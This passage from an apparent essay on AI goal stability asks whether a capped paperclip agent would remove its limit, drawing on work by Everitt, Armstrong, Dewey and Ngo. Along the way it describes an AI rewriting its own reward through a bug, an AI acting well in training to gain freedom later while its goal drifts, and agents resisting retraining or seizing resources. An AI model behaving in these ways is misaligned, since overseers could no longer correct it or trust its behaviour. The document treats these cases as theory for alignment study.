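That assumption matters if the agent already has ten thousand paperclips and nothing could ever take them away. Removing the cap would then do no harm by the agent's current goal, so without Hibbard's rule the agent might remove it for no reason. But an agent can almost never be sure that its paperclips are safe. If there is one chance in a million that its successor will someday stake the ten thousand on a similar coin toss, removing the cap lowers the expected number of paperclips by 0.005, which is enough reason for the agent to keep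 it.

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the effects of rewriting itself and judges the future by its current utility function. To show what could go wrong otherwise, they describe an AI that earns reward for playing chess through a text interface. It finds a bug that lets it set its own utility to 1 forever, so it no longer needs to win.

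A paperclip agent that mistakenly judged each possible goal by that goal's own standard would remove its cap, because the capped goal would score 10,000 and an uncapped one 500 million. But a goal that awarded a googolplex for doing nothing would score higher still, so the agent would probably end up making no paperclips. An agent might also delete its cap to save a few bytes if it wrongly assumed that changing its code would not change its later choices.

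Even an agent with neither fault could have a reason to change its goal if others would treat it better afterward. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) points out that this works only if the others can see at least part of the change. Suppose the agent has a 60 percent chance of getting its ten thousand paperclips, and a factory owner who wants a tireless worker will raise that to 90 percent if the agent removes its cap. The deal raises the agent's expected score on its present goal from 6,000 to 9,000, so it should accept. But people might just as easily reward an agent for keeping a cap, because a capped agent is less likely to take their steel. An agent that quickly became more powerful than everyone else would have little need for either deal.

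### Why a satisficer is different

A limit is less secure if it isn't part of the utility function. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, considers an agent that values every paperclip equally but is content once it expects at least 9. It can easily reach that level by becoming a maximizer, because a maximizer always takes the option with the highest expected number of paperclips.

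A reader of Armstrong's post gave an example in which a satisficer can reach its target only by becoming a maximizer. Sally is on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down, she gets 10. As a satisficer, she would accept the 9, so her expected number of paperclips would be 8.5, below her target. As a maximizer, she would hold out for 10, raising the expected number to 9. She therefore turns herself into a maximizer before the toss.

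If Sally instead has the utility function min(n, 9), ten paperclips are worth no more to her than nine, so her expected utility is 8.5 whether she changes or not, and she has no reason to change. The two versions of Sally also treat long shots differently. A 1 in 10^100 chance of winning 10^101 paperclips has an expected value of 10 paperclips, which is enough for the satisficer, but the capped Sally values it at only 9 × 10^−100. A developer who wants a limit to survive self-modification should therefore put it on the value of outcomes rather than on the expected value that the agent aims for.

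### An agent that isn't sure of its goal

So far we have assumed that the capped agent is certain of its goal, but it may not be. Its developers may have told it to make ten thousand paperclips without saying whether more would be better, or it may be unable to read its goal from its own weights. Suppose it thinks there is a 1 percent chance that its goal isn't capped.

The researcher Daniel Dewey proposed that an agent in this position should average the possible utility functions, weighting each by its probability given what the agent has observed. Here the average is:

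0.99 × min(n, 10,000) + 0.01 × n

Each paperclip adds 1 to the expected value up to the ten-thousandth and 0.01 after that. If making more has no downside, the agent will keep making them, although it is almost sure the extra ones are worthless. Raising its confidence in the cap to 99.9999 percent wouldn't stop it.

Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that Dewey's weighted sum is equivalent to a single utility function that never changes. So the agent has had the same goal throughout and hasn't removed a cap. Its utility rises much more slowly after ten thousand but never stops rising.

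The agent keeps making paperclips past its cap because the capped goal is indifferent to extra ones, so even a very weak reason to make another is enough. The 1 percent probability it gives the uncapped goal could come from a simplicity prior, but a badly worded instruction would have the same effect. A fairly weak reason against extra paperclips would also be enough to stop the agent. Suppose the capped goal counted each extra paperclip as a loss of 0.02 for the wasted steel. Making another would then add 0.01 and subtract 0.0198 on average, so the agent would stop at ten thousand.

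The right choice is less clear when making more paperclips endangers the first ten thousand. Suppose the agent must again choose between 10,000 paperclips for certain and a coin toss between a billion and none. To average the two possible goals, it has to decide how much a paperclip is worth under one compared with the other. The goals don't settle this, because the scale of a utility function has no meaning.

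| How the agent compares the two goals | Value of the certain 10,000 | Value of the coin toss | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first paperclip is worth 1 under both | 10,000 | 5,004,950 | The coin toss |
| The best result on offer is worth 1 under both | 0.9900001 | 0.5 | The certain 10,000 |

Under the first comparison, the agent follows the uncapped goal even though it thinks that goal only 1 percent likely, because hundreds of millions of paperclips are at stake under it. Under the second, the agent follows the capped goal. The choice changes at the point where a paperclip under the uncapped goal is worth about a thousandth as much as one of the first ten thousand under the capped goal.

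An agent that used the first comparison would have a good reason to ask its developers what they meant. Learning the answer before choosing would raise its expected utility by 4,950, because it would no longer gamble if its goal turned out to be capped.

### A taste for simple goals

Everitt and colleagues assume in their proof that an agent's utility doesn't depend on how it has modified itself. An agent that wanted simple goals would violate this assumption, because rewriting its goal to be simpler would directly increase its utility.

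In *Value systematization* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo describes how a preference for simplicity might change an agent's goals. He uses the term for the process by which an agent comes to treat its earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. He compares this to the way physicists came to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. Scientists balance simplicity against fit with the data, whereas an agent systematizing its values balances simplicity against what Ngo calls conservatism, the wish to keep its existing values and goals.

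Ngo's clearest example of humans systematizing their values is utilitarianism. Utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as other people but come to care mainly about maximizing welfare, which explains many of those intuitions and overrides others. According to Ngo, this appeals mostly to people who care far more about simplicity than about conservatism. Even they seldom feel the need to derive their taste in food from a single principle. Ngo thinks AIs may systematize their values much less than humans do.

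The uncapped goal could be to the capped goal what relativity was to Newton's theory. It agrees with the capped goal about every number of paperclips up to ten thousand, and it has no limit. But astronomers had evidence against Newton's theory, which got the orbit of Mercury slightly wrong. No observation could show that a capped agent was wrong to be indifferent to its 10,001st paperclip. A taste for simplicity is the only reason to remove the cap, and conservatism is a reason to keep it whenever removing it would put the first ten thousand paperclips at risk.

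Systematizing can also help an agent decide more quickly and easily when its values often conflict or don't cover new situations. But min(n, 10,000) already assigns a score to every number of paperclips. It leaves open only what counts as a paperclip, and removing the cap makes that question more pressing.

A simpler goal may also require more complicated plans. A capped agent needs to know how to run a workshop, but an uncapped one may need to know how to mine planets and travel between galaxies. Ngo raises this as a doubt about how much systematization would simplify an AI as a whole. An agent that wants its whole mind to be simple may keep its cap, because removing it would save 32 bits in the goal but could add millions to the plans.

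Simplicity can also make goals narrower. Ngo gives the example, which he calls value concretization, of an AI that values resources in general and then receives further training in which money is the only resource. Valuing only money would earn just as much reward, so if that is simpler, the AI might lose its broader interest in resources. He also suggests that if most of an agent's values merged into one broad goal, a remaining value that didn't fit might disappear. A capped want for paperclips could vanish this way without becoming uncapped.

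### Goals that shrink with everything else

Ngo has set out a more ambitious argument, which he attributes in substance to Yudkowsky and doesn't claim to endorse. Its conclusion, as he puts it in *Coalitional agency* (2024), is that the goals of increasingly intelligent AIs will become more systematized until they converge on squiggle maximization. "Squiggles" is Yudkowsky's newer name for the paperclips in the thought experiment, and it refers to tiny patterns of molecules that mean nothing to people. The argument has three premises:

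1. As AIs become more intelligent, they represent things in a more compressed form.
2. The simplest goals are broad in scope and can be scored by adding up separate parts, so they resemble squiggle maximization.
3. The pressure to compress will continue to act on AIs' goals until those goals become about as simple as they can be.

The first premise relies on the idea that intelligence consists largely of finding patterns. Someone who recognizes a cat in a picture, or a law behind a set of measurements, can store the pattern and whatever doesn't fit it instead of every detail. Ngo claims that an intelligent agent must compress its representations somehow, but he doesn't say which part of training would cause the compression.

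The second premise counts against a cap. Ngo calls a goal decomposable if an agent can score it part by part. The uncapped goal qualifies because it is additive, so an agent could score each warehouse separately, whereas a capped agent would need the overall total first. He calls a goal "broad in scope" if it has no tight limits, such as applying only in one room. The premise originally referred to unbounded goals, but he changed it after another researcher pointed out that such goals violate the usual constraints on rational choice. The argument therefore predicts something like "as many as possible in our lightcone" rather than a goal with no limits at all.

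To support the third premise, Ngo considers whether training would keep an AI's goals from drifting. An AI that understood its situation might behave well in training whatever its goal was, to earn people's trust and more freedom later. Its behavior would then depend very little on its goal, and pressure toward simplicity could change the goal without lowering the AI's reward. A paperclip agent whose goal had lost its cap might still stop at ten thousand paperclips in every training run.

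### Whether a cap survives compression

Critics of the argument object that compression should preserve what it compresses. Suppose a program's goal is to pick 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 from the numbers one to ten. Once it learns what even numbers are, it can store this as "pick an even number", which is a shorter description of the same goal. Likewise, an agent that learned to write 10,000 as a power of ten would need fewer bits to store its cap, but the cap would be just as low.

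Ngo replies that learning can also break the concepts in a goal. Someone who believes the earth is flat might want to reach its edge. After learning that it is round, they could keep this goal only by imagining a world with different physics and fake photographs from space. It is more natural to adapt the goal, perhaps to going into space or traveling to the poles. *Coalitional agency* gives the example of a medieval believer whose highest goal is for their soul to go to heaven, and who later concludes that neither souls nor heaven exist.

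This answer works for confused or messy concepts, but the number ten thousand is neither, and no discovery in physics will change it. A discovery could more easily change the concept of a paperclip, or the diamond maximizer's concept of carbon. If new knowledge forces the agent to restate its goal, the number is one of the parts most likely to stay the same.

Another objection is that smarter creatures seem to have more complicated goals. A dog wants more kinds of things than a single-celled paramecium does, and a person wants more kinds of things than a dog does. The mathematician Terence Tao wants to prove theorems that most people couldn't understand. A smarter mind may store each idea more compactly, but it has many more ideas.

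Ngo concedes that intelligent minds don't compress everything. In principle someone could work out chemistry from fundamental physics, but remembering some chemistry is much quicker. A park ranger who learns about evolution doesn't forget the facts about individual animals, but gains a theory that organizes them. Ngo therefore weakens the first premise to say that smarter minds are more systematic, with a few simple ideas at the top that explain many detailed ones below. He admits that he can't justify even this rigorously. If he is right, Tao's projects might all serve a few simple final goals. But a capped goal could also be at the top of such a hierarchy, since every detail of a plan to make ten thousand paperclips can follow from wanting ten thousand paperclips.

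A preference for simplicity may also be a habit wrongly carried over from beliefs to values. Thinkers who favor simple theories tend to make better predictions, but a goal isn't a prediction. People might still simplify their values because simple principles are easier to reason with or explain, or because moral philosophers admire simple theories. An AI may not share those motives.

One of Ngo's two answers is that there is no sharp line between goals and beliefs. Wanting something as a means is much like believing that it would help, and he thinks that even wanting something for its own sake is roughly like believing that it would be good. If so, whatever simplifies an agent's beliefs may also simplify its goals. But a capped agent can want paperclips without believing that they are good in any further sense. If it did think that goodness was a fact it could be wrong about, it would look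 for the right goal, and it would have no obvious reason to expect that goal to be making more paperclips.

His other answer is that an agent pursuing its goals intensively will keep running into cases that its concepts don't cover. If it decides each one arbitrarily, its concepts will become very complicated, so it has a reason to look for general principles. That is a good reason to simplify the definition of a paperclip, but it doesn't apply to the cap.

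### Whether the agent would resist

Ngo's own strongest doubt is that AIs would try to keep their goals from changing, for the same reason the capped agent refused to create an uncapped successor. *Coalitional agency* pictures an agent's existing goals as members of a coalition that bargain with another goal, which is to make them more systematic. Squiggle maximization would result only in the extreme case where the systematizing goal could overpower all the others. A goal the agent formed early, when it was less capable, might keep its influence by securing it in advance, much as Ngo's childhood goals still affect what he does.

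*Value systematization* adds that early human-level AIs may be more conservative than people. Human brains have less capacity and learn from less data than artificial networks, so they may need to simplify more.

But an agent's wish to keep its cap protects the cap only if the agent can influence its own training, for example by choosing its training data or persuading its developers. Otherwise, training could change its goal without its consent. Ngo also admits that the coalition is speculative. It requires goals that can act in their own interests, and agreements that later versions of the agent will keep even when they turn out to be disadvantageous. A capped goal fits oddly into such a coalition, because a goal of having ten thousand paperclips is fully satisfied once they are safe. It would give the agent a reason to oppose an uncapped successor only as far as that successor endangered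 them.

### What else would go with the cap

If pressure toward simplicity is strong enough to make an agent drop the number from "ten thousand paperclips", it might also make the agent replace the paperclips with something easier to define. To see whether it would, suppose the agent judges the change by its current goal and counts each bit it saves in its goal as worth a certain number of paperclips.

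In the earlier comparison, removing the cap saved 32 bits, while replacing paperclips with iron atoms could save nearly 8 million. The capped agent would lose at most 10,000 paperclips' worth of utility from the replacement, because its utility can't go higher than that. So if a bit is worth more than about 0.00125 of a paperclip to the agent, it will give up paperclips. If a bit is worth less than that, removing the cap is worth less than 0.04 of a paperclip. Even a 1 in 100,000 chance that an uncapped successor would take the coin toss would lower the agent's expected utility by 0.05, so it would keep both its paperclips and its cap.

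The result changes if simplicity depends on the concepts an agent already has, as Ngo thinks it does. An agent that needs the concept of a paperclip to understand the world can refer to that concept in its goal instead of defining it again, and a reference to one of a million concepts takes only about 20 bits. Giving up paperclips would then save at most 20 bits, so the agent would do so only if it valued a bit at more than 500 paperclips. Removing the cap would still save 32 bits. If the added risk to the first ten thousand paperclips is an expected loss of only 0.05 of a paperclip, the agent would need to value a bit at only about 0.0016 of a paperclip. An agent with a moderate preference for simplicity could therefore remove the cap and keep the paperclips.

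Counted this way, the objection that appealing to simplicity proves too much is much weaker, and the agent's choice depends mainly on how much danger an uncapped successor would create. If the successor was certain to face the coin toss, a bit would have to be worth more than 156 paperclips for the agent to remove its cap. There are also more ordinary dangers. For example, an uncapped successor might try to seize a steelworks, and people might respond by switching it off and melting down its stock.

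The order of the changes could also matter. Once the agent had removed its cap, giving up paperclips would mean losing every paperclip it could ever have made, not just ten thousand. A small early simplification, removing the cap, could therefore keep the agent from later making the larger one of giving up paperclips.

People who simplify their values sometimes go further than removing limits. Some utilitarians think welfare consists of many goods, others reduce it to satisfying preferences, and others to pleasure. A few would fill the universe with whatever arrangement of matter produces pleasure most efficiently. Ngo treats these positions as different compromises between simplicity and keeping existing values. Each simplification changes what they want more of, but not how much of it they want. He also doubts that a very intelligent AI would find squiggles the simplest thing to want, because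 it would have concepts at many scales, and "maximize power" might be just as simple.

A preference for simple goals is itself an additional goal, so an agent that wants ten thousand paperclips and simple goals could simplify its goals by dropping that preference and keeping its cap. Ngo calls simplicity a meta-value, a value about other values, which means it might not apply to itself. But if the agent can exempt one value from simplification, it needs a further reason not to exempt its cap too.
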